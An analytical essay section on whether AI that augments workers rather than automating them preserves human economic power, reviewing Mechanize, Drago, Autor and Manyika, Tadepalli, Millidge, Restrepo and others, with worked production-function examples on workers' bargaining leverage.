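The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, take the argument furthest. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say that deciding between agents that automate whole jobs and tools that assist people is a "false choice". They agree that AI will augment people in the short run, because its abilities are still limited, but they expect full substitutes for human labour to be far more competitive in the long run.

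Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning a room. An inventor can give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, but somebody still has to be in each room. If the inventor builds a robot that cleans by itself, a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without any human cleaners. Human time limits the output of every augmented process, and automation removes that limit. This explains why customers would want the robot if it cleaned as well and cost no more. It does not show that engineers can build such a machine for every job. For that, Barnett and colleagues rely on the claim that a machine can in principle perform any task.

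Barnett and colleagues cite the history of invention to support their premise that nobody can stop automation. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and bureaucracies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they choose. In their view, societies could hold back nuclear power and human cloning, two apparent exceptions, only because nuclear power has good substitutes and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

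The cases of simultaneous invention are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. But they concern what people discover, and much of the dispute over augmentation is about what firms build with discoveries they already share. For example, firms can use the same language model to build a search tool for an examiner or an agent that replaces her.

Barnett and colleagues also accept that bans and regulations can delay a technology, so their argument doesn't rule out the delay that Drago and Laine want. They oppose delay because they think full automation is desirable, since it could bring material abundance and medical cures that greatly extend billions of lives. That claim is separate from the four premises, and a reader could accept all four and still want the augmentation phase to last as long as possible.

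### Work records as training data

Augmentation may speed up replacement by generating training data. When a person corrects an AI assistant, the exchange records both what the AI did and what a competent person would have done. An examiner's search software, for example, could log her queries, the documents she marks as relevant, and the changes she makes to a draft. A developer could train the next version on these logs, which would include many examples of work the AI does poorly. That version would need fewer corrections, and after enough rounds the office might no longer need the examiner.

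Unger and Narayanan, who favour collaboration, concede much of this, since the agents they propose need the same records. They say companies already collect them, such as Mercor, which specialises in doing so, and Meta, which studies its own employees "the better to replace them". They find it paradoxical that firms gather the records mostly for automation when they could equally support collaboration. They still reject the idea that AI's internal logic favours automation. The records alone don't determine which kind of agent a company will build, but a company that has paid for them to build an assistant has already paid part of the cost of building a replacement.

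An AI agent can learn only so much from the records. A log of an examiner's screen may omit her phone call with the applicant, or her reason for distrusting a document. In a fast-moving field, an agent trained on last year's records learns last year's work. Tasks that nobody has done before have no records at all, which suggests that creating new tasks could protect people for longer than helping them with existing ones. The protection would still wear off if people did the new work with software that logged it. Contracts and laws about who may train on the logs could slow this down, so how fast the protection wears off depends partly on whether the premise that nobody can restrain automation is true.

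### The case that people can steer the technology

Drago's *Technocalvinism* replied to Mechanize in October 2025. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago uses it for the belief that technology follows a course beyond human control, so nobody is to blame for speeding it up. He mainly disputes the premises that nobody can stop automation and that those who take humans out of the work win.

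Drago begins with counterexamples to the claim that societies converge on the same inventions. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a road more than sixty miles long without wheeled vehicles. He argues that a lack of draught animals doesn't fully explain this, because people could have pushed carts themselves. So a society may leave a better technology unused even when it has everything it needs. That is a fair objection to Mechanize's broadest claim, but the Aztecs had no rivals with carts until the Spanish arrived. Drago himself says that complex states did not arise in places that lacked the kind of competition that produced them elsewhere. AI companies have many competitors, so these cases do little to show that a company could keep people involved in the work and survive.

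Renewable energy is a better example for Drago. It was once much more expensive than fossil fuels, but governments and investors paid for it, and its costs fell as production grew until it could compete. Drago calls this differential technological development, or speeding up a less harmful technology so that it can replace a more harmful one. He adds that AI was also funded before it was commercially viable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return.

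Drago suggests two ways to do the same for augmentation. One is talent, because so few researchers can advance the field that their choice of employer matters. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, and he refused. The other is what Drago calls a "countermarket", in which people whose jobs are threatened will pay for tools that help them compete. There are more individuals than large companies to sell to, and consumer products tend to improve faster than business software. Augmentation could therefore become cheaper and better faster than automation, as solar power did relative to coal.

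The comparison with solar power is weak because cheaper solar panels do not make coal plants cheaper, whereas assistants and autonomous agents can run on the same models. Revenue from millions of assistant users would help pay for models that also make better agents, and their use of assistants could produce more training data. For a lasting advantage, augmentation would need improvements that do not transfer easily to agents, such as an interface that makes better use of human judgment. The countermarket also needs customers with an income. Drago acknowledges that if too many people lose their work, augmentation could become too expensive compared with the alternatives, which is why he wants to act now.

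He says that people could stay competitive through augmentation for a long time, perhaps forever, but he can't guarantee it, and he also plans for the possibility that they won't. His proposals include powerful narrow systems and the personal agents of *The Intelligence Curse*, which would do more to preserve their owners' income than their labour. His view on whether people will keep doing the work themselves is closer to Mechanize's than his title suggests.

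They disagree more about what happens afterwards. Drago quotes an earlier guess by Barnett that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize expects people to live on investments, welfare and charity instead, while Drago thinks it is reckless for people to depend on the goodwill of governments and companies that no longer need them.

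Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Mechanize ends its essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing the personal AI he recommends. Drago argues that a company that truly thought automation was inevitable would not need to persuade anyone to help. But Mechanize openly says it wants to speed automation up, and people can reasonably try to speed up something they think will happen anyway.

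### Half-finished automation

The remaining reply concerns how AI would come to work alone. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, an essay in The Atlantic, the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika (2025) reject the assumption that firms can automate a job badly at first and keep improving until they get it right. They compare this to jumping halfway across a canyon as practice for jumping the whole way. They argue that a tool built to replace an expert, if it fails to do so, is usually also a poor tool for the expert. They cite an AI system for reading X-rays that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists but did not make radiologists more accurate on average when they used it, partly because they could not tell when to trust it.

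Their main example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged as designed, returning control to a startled crew amid at least nineteen warning and caution messages. The plane could still fly normally, and the pilots could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping the wings level. But the autopilot had left them with little recent practice at flying by hand, and they could not make sense of what was happening.

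Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows the plane's direction, pitch and speed in the pilot's line of sight. With the display, the pilot keeps flying and so stays in practice. If it fails during a landing, her hands are already on the controls. Airlines have found fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing systems.

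According to this reply, a person can add more than cost and delay, because she may prevent a disaster when the automation fails. Firms that drop people also don't always win, since they can do so too early. In 1984, General Motors opened a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, that was supposed to need hardly any workers. The robots tried to attach Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another, and the company closed the plant in 1992.

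Autor and Manyika disagree with the premise about quality mainly on timing. They wrote in August 2025 that AI would probably not be ready for full automation "for most of the next decade", and agents have improved considerably since. They expect AI to take over some diagnostic work and think it may eventually take over driving entirely. They also acknowledge that robotics has advanced greatly since Saginaw. Their argument therefore gives firms good reason to keep people only until the technology is ready to replace them.

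The canyon comparison also fits some jobs better than others. It fits a cockpit, where a failure can kill everyone on board and a pilot has seconds to respond. A patent office could automate in smaller steps. It might let agents reject incomplete applications, then let them decide the simplest cases, and correct their mistakes on appeal. It would need fewer examiners at each stage.

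## The view that augmentation is the wrong thing to aim at

A patent office that automates its work in steps needs fewer examiners only if the number of applications stays roughly the same. If faster, cheaper examination attracted enough new applications, the office might have to hire. Tadepalli (2026) generalizes this point in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, arguing that AI's effect on workers depends on the economy, so nobody can build the benefit into a tool. Other critics find the distinction between augmentation and automation too vague to guide anyone, or think people would be safer owning or governing AI than working alongside it. Most of these critics share at least part of the worry about people losing power, but would protect that power in other ways.

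### What happens when prices fall

Tadepalli's first example is fertilizer, which makes farm workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks, so by the usual definition it augments them. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Suppose a farm's ten workers grow 100 tonnes of grain, and fertilizer raises each worker's output from 10 tonnes to 12. If the lower price leads people to buy 105 tonnes, the farm needs about nine workers. It needs all ten only if sales reach 120 tonnes. Economists call how strongly sales respond to price the price elasticity of demand. If prices fall in line with productivity, employment rises when sales grow faster than output per worker and falls when they grow more slowly.

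The same mechanism can make automation good for workers. When a machine takes over part of the work and the product gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that producers need more workers in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Tadepalli gives the example of cash machines, drawing on *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). Cash machines did part of the tellers' job, but banks then opened more branches, and each branch needed tellers. Teller employment fell later, when the iPhone made mobile banking possible and customers needed branches less.

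The cash machine did less for tellers than Tadepalli suggests. According to Oks's figures, the average branch lost over a third of its tellers from 1988 to 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by over 40%. Those changes roughly cancel out, since two-thirds as many tellers per branch in 1.4 times as many branches is about 93% of the original number. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches. Ford School's *Automated teller machine (ATM)* reports that the number of American tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, but the whole economy grew over that period. The figures show that an occupation can survive automation of its main task, but not that the automation made it grow.

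Tadepalli also makes the doubtful claim that the iPhone "certainly" fits Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of pro-worker technology. A banking app lets customers make transfers that a teller used to handle, which looks like automation of the teller's work even though the phone has many other uses. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that most real technologies combine several of their five kinds. Tadepalli's broader point still holds, because someone who tried to protect tellers by discouraging cash machines would have targeted the wrong device.

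Tadepalli's last case is a search tool for patent examiners. Acemoglu and colleagues describe it as pro-worker AI, but they concede that the label depends on whether the office uses the time saved to hire fewer examiners. Tadepalli calls this a "really tenuous categorization" on which to base policy. An official awarding a research grant would have to guess, before the tool existed, how the office would use it and how many applications would arrive.

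Acemoglu and colleagues have a partial answer. Their strong claim is only about new tasks, which they distinguish from more of the same work. Under the Jevons paradox, there is more work of a kind that people already do, which may employ more of them without making any of them harder to replace. New tasks call for expertise that few people have yet. The title "data scientist", for example, dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. Tadepalli is counting how many workers employers need, while Acemoglu and colleagues care more about what workers' skills are worth.

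Even so, new expertise pays only if there is demand for what it produces. New occupations are also hard to foresee. American statistical agencies did not recognise data science as an occupation until 2018, ten years after the title appeared, and an official choosing among research grants in 2005 could hardly have known it was coming. New tasks are therefore a good answer to the claim that no technology reliably favours workers, but a weaker one to the claim that governments can't pick such technologies in advance.

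In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans points out a tension in the definition of pro-worker technology. Such technology is supposed to make workers more capable and their expertise more valuable, but expertise becomes less scarce, and so less valuable, as more people gain it. Education has the same effect. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Schools then taught everyone, but nobody concludes that universal schooling is bad for workers.

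Acemoglu and colleagues see a version of this problem in their imagined tool for training aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft. In a few years the trainees will be the established workforce, and an improved version of the tool will bring them new competitors. They say this worries them less, because most people dislike competition. But this later competition means new tasks are unambiguously good for workers only while the tasks are new.

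Gans's example also suggests that the price of a skill is a poor measure of human influence. Mass literacy took away scribes' bargaining power, but it let far more people read laws and newspapers and organise politically. An AI system that taught everyone to read a patent claim might lower examiners' pay but help the public object to bad patents.

Gans would identify what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution from fossil fuels, before promoting any particular kind of AI. Tadepalli would concentrate on sharing the gains. He thinks some of the policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose, such as taxing software and labour equally, are coherent but amount to redistribution under another name. Neither writer addresses what happens to people's power if they receive a share of the gains without contributing to them. Tadepalli's argument also does not affect the case for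 augmentation as a form of oversight, because even if a search tool halved the number of examiners, those who remained would still read the documents and could catch a mistake.

### Who controls the technology

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) replies to Brynjolfsson's complaint that AI researchers have tried too hard to imitate people. Gonçalves first objects that the distinction between augmentation and automation is vague. He cites nineteenth-century knitting frames, which still needed an operator but could produce far more than any craftsman. The frame arguably augmented its operator, but it also destroyed the livelihoods of several other textile workers.

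Word processors raise the same difficulty. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed them but resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023, because word processors saved them labour while AI threatened to replace their storytelling skill. A reader of Tadepalli's essay remarks that word processors also eliminated the jobs of typists in typing pools. The same program therefore augmented screenwriters while automating the work of typists. "Augmentation" describes a tool's effect on a particular group of workers, so anyone who uses the word should say which group they mean.

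This vagueness alone does not defeat the case for augmentation. Many useful distinctions have unclear borders, and an agent that issues patents with no examiner present is a clear case of automation. Gonçalves's second, more serious objection is that the idea of a Turing Trap "obscures the possibility of democratic control over the technology". Brynjolfsson used Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as an example of someone who augmented the bookstore instead of automating it. Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. He adds that in an Amazon warehouse it is hard to tell whether the machines augment the workers or the other way around.

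If he is right, an employer can provide augmentation without giving up any control. AI companies can also easily adopt the term. Tadepalli quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in May 2026 that the company wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than entities that replace them. Data & Society's *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, by contrast, describes an industry whose promised future depends on automating jobs and displacing workers while it strengthens its own power.

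Gonçalves suggests questioning the economic model that concentrates the wealth from automation, and asks why people contest the automation of office work but often accept it for manual work. He doesn't describe how democratic control would operate. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* is more concrete and proposes making collective bargaining easier so that most workers can negotiate over how their employers use AI. An essay from Loyola University Chicago treats the issue as one of control rights. Developers trained their models on books, software and discussion that countless people produced, but private companies decide who may use the results and at what price.

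Collective bargaining works only while employers need something from the workers. The screenwriters could strike over AI because the studios still wanted their scripts. A union of patent examiners might win the right to approve every new tool, but it would find that right much harder to defend once the office could run without examiners. Workers' control over technology therefore depends partly on their economic leverage. They might use that leverage to win legal rights over AI, then rely on those rights when the leverage weakens. In that case, a period of augmentation would be useful even to people who, like Gonçalves, don't think augmentation should be the goal.

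### Owning the machines

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that even if people owned the AI systems, they could not live indefinitely on the profits while machines did the work. Millidge considers a favourable case in which the change is gradual and peaceful and people own all the capital at the start.

Millidge compares today's owners of capital with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system, and they were well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players at best. Millidge thinks this happened partly because the form of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways. The owners of today's land, companies and patents may likewise not own whatever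 becomes most valuable in an AI economy.

Aristocrats could in principle have put money into every new industry. Millidge replies that nobody can invest in a whole economy while it is changing, because most of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily buy into. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives a current example. When they wrote it, an American could not invest directly in the AI company xAI through an ordinary workplace retirement account, but the sultan of Oman could invest in the company.

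Millidge also argues that owners never capture all the value their capital creates. A feudal landlord could take nearly all of the surplus in rent because he knew what each field would yield. He didn't know what a factory would yield, so the industrialist who rented his land kept much of the gain. Independent AI agents could similarly keep part of what they earned and reinvest it. Even small losses to the original owners would compound. If the owners keep 99% of the value in each round of investment, their share falls to half after 69 rounds (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). Millidge thinks that established owners today probably keep less than 50%. At 50%, their share would drop below 1% after seven rounds, and faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

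That calculation assumes that none of the newcomers' wealth flows back to people. A tax on that wealth could stop the decline, so the result depends partly on whether people still control the state. But Millidge's remaining reason would apply even if people kept every share. Investors know much less about a company than its managers do, and have less reason to follow any one company closely. If AI systems ran the companies and were faster and better informed than the shareholders, people could lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership.

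When Millidge posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. This barely weakens his argument, because he expects people to live better than they do now while their share of wealth and power shrinks. A reader raised a stronger objection. If researchers found a competitive way to align AI with its owners, those owners would be like aristocrats who entered the Industrial Revolution with industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them, in proportion to the capital they held. People might then keep most of the capital.

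Millidge's forecast that wealth will pass to AI systems therefore depends on AI systems keeping what they earn. His historical evidence is that industrialists displaced aristocrats, but the industrialists were people. The evidence more directly supports the prediction that a few founders and early investors will displace everyone else, which could happen even with perfectly obedient AI.

His own remedy is to prevent populations of AI agents that can copy themselves, trade and fund themselves. He would allow agents that automate a business process or organise an event, as long as only people do long-term planning. Governments could help by requiring a human in the loop, or at least systems that people can audit and control. This would keep people directing AI but protect very few jobs. Millidge believes companies have little economic reason to build independent long-term agents. Another LessWrong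 reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue a distant goal is worth more than one who can't.

### Redistribution and AI delegates

Tadepalli's preferred remedy does not require ordinary people to own anything. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, unless the rich become unusually generous or something breaks up inherited fortunes, a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be global partly because poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machinery and know-how that make their underused workers more productive. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht examines which assumptions this conclusion needs, including how easily machines replace workers and who ends up paying the tax. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts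 that the conclusion follows from its premises, but asks why anyone should assume that people would still own the capital or be in charge in such a world.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would also give the state leverage over the people it pays. Augmentation has an advantage here if it works, because people would earn their income by doing something that others need.

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to pay for human participation in important sectors, but they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value a limit sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and if only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least power. A rule that keeps people in jobs machines could do more cheaply has the same problems. Redistribution lets a country automate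 fully and tax the result, so it may reduce output less than protecting the jobs would.

They also propose developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep pace with other AI systems. An inventor's delegate, for example, could argue with the patent office's agent at the same speed and in the same detail, so the inventor would have a voice in the process without working in it. Drago and Laine's personal agents would play a similar role in the economy.

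An AI delegate is useful only to the extent that it acts in its owner's interests, and she may be unable to check whether it does. Millidge's point about investors and managers applies to her as well, since the delegate would know more than she does and act faster. This gap would matter much less if researchers learned to align AI reliably with individual people. Delegates are therefore a promising defence against disempowerment only if people have already solved much of the problem of controlling AI. Even a loyal delegate may fail to protect an owner who has no property, scarce skills or enforceable rights, because it would have nothing to bargain with.

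### Who gets augmented

Augmentation may also strengthen the wrong people. Suppose a minister runs a department of a thousand officials, and AI assistants make her and ten advisers so productive that they can do the department's work themselves. She still sets policy and makes the decisions, so AI has augmented her in the ordinary sense. But a thousand officials could once delay, leak or refuse to carry out an order, and now only the ten advisers can.

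Kulveit and colleagues describe why this would appeal to people in power. Human officials can build rival power bases, take bribes or defy an order out of conviction, while AI systems that remain under control do none of these. Each of the ten advisers would be harder to replace than any official was before, and the minister would have to keep them loyal, but everyone else would matter less to her. The same could happen in a company or an army, and none of this requires anyone to lose control of an AI system.

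*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how society could become static, with a permanent ruling caste, if wealth replaces work as the source of power. Members of that caste would have less incentive to care about other people. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a description of the best case as a much richer, more unequal and unprecedentedly static Norway. Everyone would live well from AI, as Norwegians do from oil, but a person without capital would have almost no chance of affecting the wider world.

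Giving everyone a good assistant, as Drago and Laine propose, would help people start businesses and defend their interests. It would not make them equal, because a minister's assistant could use a budget, a police force and confidential files that a cleaner's assistant could not. The law could keep the minister dependent on other people by requiring many separate officials to take part in important decisions, even if she and her advisers could make those decisions alone. Such a rule would give up some of the speed that the assistants provide, so governments would be tempted to drop it in an emergency or when a rival state moved faster.

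## Whether staying in production keeps workers' bargaining power

The minister's thousand officials had some power over her because her department could not run without them. Workers can keep their jobs without keeping that kind of power. Civil service rules may give a patent examiner who signs finished drafts a secure post and a good salary, but if her office could send out the drafts unsigned, it would lose little if she stopped work. Refuse collectors usually earn less, but a city's residents notice within days when they strike.

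Workers' bargaining power depends on how much others would lose if the workers stopped working, which is different from whether they have jobs or how much they earn. Statistical agencies regularly measure employment and wages, but they can't measure bargaining power in the same way because people usually keep working.

### What others lose when people stop

Economists often describe production with this formula:

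Y = [a(BL)^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, L is the amount of human labour, and K is capital, which here includes buildings, machines and AI systems that work without people. B is the productivity of each hour of labour, so AI that makes people better at their work raises B. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of labour in production. The number r, which must be below 1, sets how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that if wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 2% more capital per worker.

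Suppose everybody stops working, so that L is zero. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = (BL)^a × K^(1 − a). The labour and capital terms are multiplied together, so output is zero without labour. If the elasticity is below 1, r is negative, and output also falls to zero as labour disappears, however much capital there is.

If the elasticity is above 1, capital can produce something by itself. Let s be labour's share of income before the stoppage. If workers and owners of capital each earn what the last unit of labour or capital adds to output, s equals labour's part of the expression in square brackets, a(BL)^r, divided by the whole expression. Capital's part is then 1 − s of the whole. Once labour's part disappears, output falls to (1 − s)^(1/r) of its former level, so the fraction lost is:

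1 − (1 − s)^(1/r)

At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and 1/r is 2. If labour's share is 60%, the loss is 1 − 0.4², or 84% of output. If labour's share is 10%, the loss is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Other elasticities give other losses:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if labour's share is 60% | Output lost if labour's share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 99% | 41% |
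| 2 | 84% | 19% |
| 4 | 71% | 13% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 60% | 10% |

These figures illustrate the formula and do not estimate the elasticity of any real economy. They show that labour's share of income alone is a poor guide to workers' leverage. Workers who earn a tenth of national income might be able to stop all production or hardly any of it, depending on how well machines can replace them.

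When people stop work, employers lose output but save wages. Suppose output is 100, workers earn 60 of it, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2. If everyone stops work, output falls to 16. The owners of capital keep all of it, but they had 40 before, so they lose 24. If workers had earned only 10, the owners' income would fall from 90 to 81. If capital were a perfect substitute for labour, the owners would lose nothing, because output would fall by exactly the amount they saved in wages. In that case, people could have jobs and earn money but have no leverage over the owners.

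### Augmentation can lower labour's share

Suppose bakers learn to knead twice as fast, but their bakery has the same number of ovens. Oven time becomes scarce, so the ovens' owner may gain more than the bakers. The formula gives the same result for a whole economy when capital is a poor substitute for labour.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. Output again starts at 100, with a labour share of 60%. If augmentation doubles B while capital stays fixed, labour's term in the brackets halves from 0.6 to 0.3, and the sum falls from 1 to 0.7. Because the exponent outside the brackets is −1, output rises to 100/0.7, or about 143. Labour's share falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Workers' total income rises by about 2%, from 60 to 61, while capital owners' income rises from 40 to about 82.

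Output without labour is still zero, so workers could stop production as completely as before, and the owners would have more to lose. The fall in labour's share would therefore overstate workers' loss of power. If B doubled a second time, labour income would be 17% below its starting level, but workers would still be indispensable.

Over time, owners would probably invest in more capital because it earned more. If capital also doubled, output would reach 200 and labour's share would return to 60%. This fits Acemoglu and colleagues' judgement that labour-augmenting technology has little effect on labour's share.

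Automation can also affect the formula by giving capital abilities that only people had, which can raise the elasticity itself. If the elasticity rose from 0.5 to 2 while labour's share stayed at 60%, a complete stoppage would reduce output by 84% instead of 100%. In principle, this could happen before anyone lost a job or took a pay cut. A patent office that buys AI agents and keeps them in reserve has already reduced its examiners' leverage, even if the examiners keep working for the same salary.

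### Acting together, and employers' responses

The formula describes what happens if everyone stops working, but a worker who stops alone has much less effect. At a labour share of 60%, if 1% of the workforce stops, output falls by about 0.6% whatever the elasticity. That is roughly what those workers earned, so their employers lose almost nothing because they no longer pay those wages.

The loss of output grows faster than the number of strikers. At an elasticity of 0.5, output falls by 37.5% if half the workforce stops, although those workers earned only 30% of it. If nine in ten stop, output falls by 84%, although they earned 54%. Workers who are indispensable as a group therefore need unions or some other way to act together to use their position. They also need savings, since a general strike cuts off the strikers' own food and electricity too. A small group in critical jobs, such as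 the electricians who keep data centres running, can have leverage on its own, but most people do not have such jobs.

During a sudden strike, a company has to manage with the machines it owns, but over ten years it can buy different machines and redesign the work around them, so the elasticity is usually higher over a longer period. Workers' strong bargaining power gives the company a reason to make these changes.

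Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share* describes how the incentive to automate could undermine the hope that people will keep finding new work. The essay starts from two scenarios by the economists Korinek and Suh. In one, human tasks can become more complex without limit, so some work always remains beyond automation. In the other, the brain's finite capacity limits how complex tasks can become, and automation eventually overtakes all of them. Nottingham hoped that augmentation could help people master ever more complex tasks, and so keep the world closer to the first scenario. But Nottingham found it a sobering objection that companies have an incentive to automate human work as long as wages are significant. Keeping labour valuable therefore also increases the reward for replacing it.

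Korinek and Suh also consider reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even if machines could do them. Reserving enough jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output. People in those jobs would have bargaining power only as long as the law barred machines from doing them.

### AI that can only advise

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares AI that can work alone with AI that can only advise people. In its model, people have equal time but different amounts of knowledge. Each piece of work involves a problem of unknown difficulty, and the person doing it produces something only if she can solve the problem. If she can't, she can ask someone who knows more, which takes some of that person's time. Less knowledgeable people therefore become workers who handle routine problems,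 and more knowledgeable people become "solvers" who handle the exceptions. In a patent office, for example, a junior examiner might process ordinary applications and take unusual ones to a senior colleague.

In the model, AI is computing power that firms can turn into agents, all with the same fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can be workers or solvers, while non-autonomous agents can only be solvers, either because they can't work alone or because regulators forbid it. In both versions, computing power is plentiful compared with human time.

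The least knowledgeable people gain most from AI that can only advise, because it gives them answers they used to need an expert for and doesn't compete with them for routine work. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI, because they can supervise large numbers of cheap agents. Autonomous AI that knows only about as much as an ordinary worker can leave the least knowledgeable people worse off, because it competes with them for work and the best experts switch from helping them to supervising the agents. If autonomous AI knows as much as an expert, the least knowledgeable people gain from its advice, though less than they would from AI that can only advise.

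Much of this difference comes from the price of computing power. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1, and AI can solve 85% of problems. One unit of computing power can advise two people who can solve none by themselves, and together they produce 1.7 on average. If the AI can also work alone, that unit could earn 0.85 without them, so a firm has to pay 0.85 to rent it, which leaves 0.425 for each person. If the AI can only advise, there is more computing power than people can use, so some of it stays idle and its price falls to zero. Each person then earns 0.85, twice as much as before, even though the AI gives the same advice.

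Ide and Talamàs offer a more exact version of Brynjolfsson's argument in "The Turing Trap" that people do better when production can't go on without them. They study wages and do not discuss strikes, but their model clearly implies that workers have more leverage when AI can only advise, because production then stops if they stop work, whereas AI that can work alone would keep it going.

The restriction lowers output because it leaves some computing power idle. Some people also earn less than they would without any AI, because AI now gives the advice they used to give. In the model, the owners of computing power earn nothing from it under the restriction, so they would have a strong reason to oppose the restriction. The most knowledgeable people would also earn more if the restriction ended. The model doesn't cover whether a government could resist such opponents, nor does it cover AI that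 knows more than everyone. If autonomous AI could solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people would be worse off.

### When compute can replace all work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo asks what happens to wages in the long run if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and computing power then grows without limit. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, with machines doing the physical part.

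Restrepo divides work according to whether growth depends on it. Without more "bottleneck" work, either the economy eventually stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. Examples may include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining national security. The economy can keep growing without more "supplementary" work, which may include hospitality, crafts, design and the work of courts. Restrepo shows that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too. If only people produced energy, for instance, the supply of energy would soon limit the rest of the economy, so it would be worth using a great deal of computing power to automate energy production. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

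In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes:

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to reproduce everything that people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Labour and capital now add together, as in the last row of the table above, instead of multiplying each other as they do at an elasticity of 1.

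Wages do not fall to zero, because a person earns the value of the computing power that her work saves. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If a competitive economy employs them outside the zone, their work must be worth at least as much there. The argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that people own the land as well, so their wages and rents together would still rise, though this is less reassuring for people who own no land and have to pay rent.

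In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income tends to zero because computing power keeps growing while the capacity of human brains stays the same. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all the computers in the economy can perform about 10^21. By these figures, eight billion brains still have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all computers, and computing power would have to double about 13 times to match even the lower estimate. Computers could catch up much sooner if AI needs fewer operations than a brain to do the same work. In the very long run, computing capacity might reach 10^54 operations per second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

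Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". If everyone stopped work in this AGI economy, output would fall by exactly the wages they had earned, and the owners of computing power would be no worse off. People could therefore earn more than they do today yet have no economic leverage. The same holds for people who do supplementary work, such as a hotel's human staff. Guests might be sorry to see them leave, but growth would continue.

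Some workers might gain bargaining power before losing it. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, people who do the last tasks AI can't do may earn a large premium, since the rest of the economy depends on their work. Their pay drops suddenly when AI learns to do those tasks. A union of such workers would be strongest shortly before its members became replaceable, and might have little warning. If computing power is the scarce resource, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout.

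Restrepo's results follow from his assumptions and do not predict whether or when AGI will arrive. His most debatable assumption is that enough computing power can substitute for a human in any job, including a therapist's. If people keep insisting on human therapists, judges or teachers at any price, some human work would remain indispensable even with AGI.

### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

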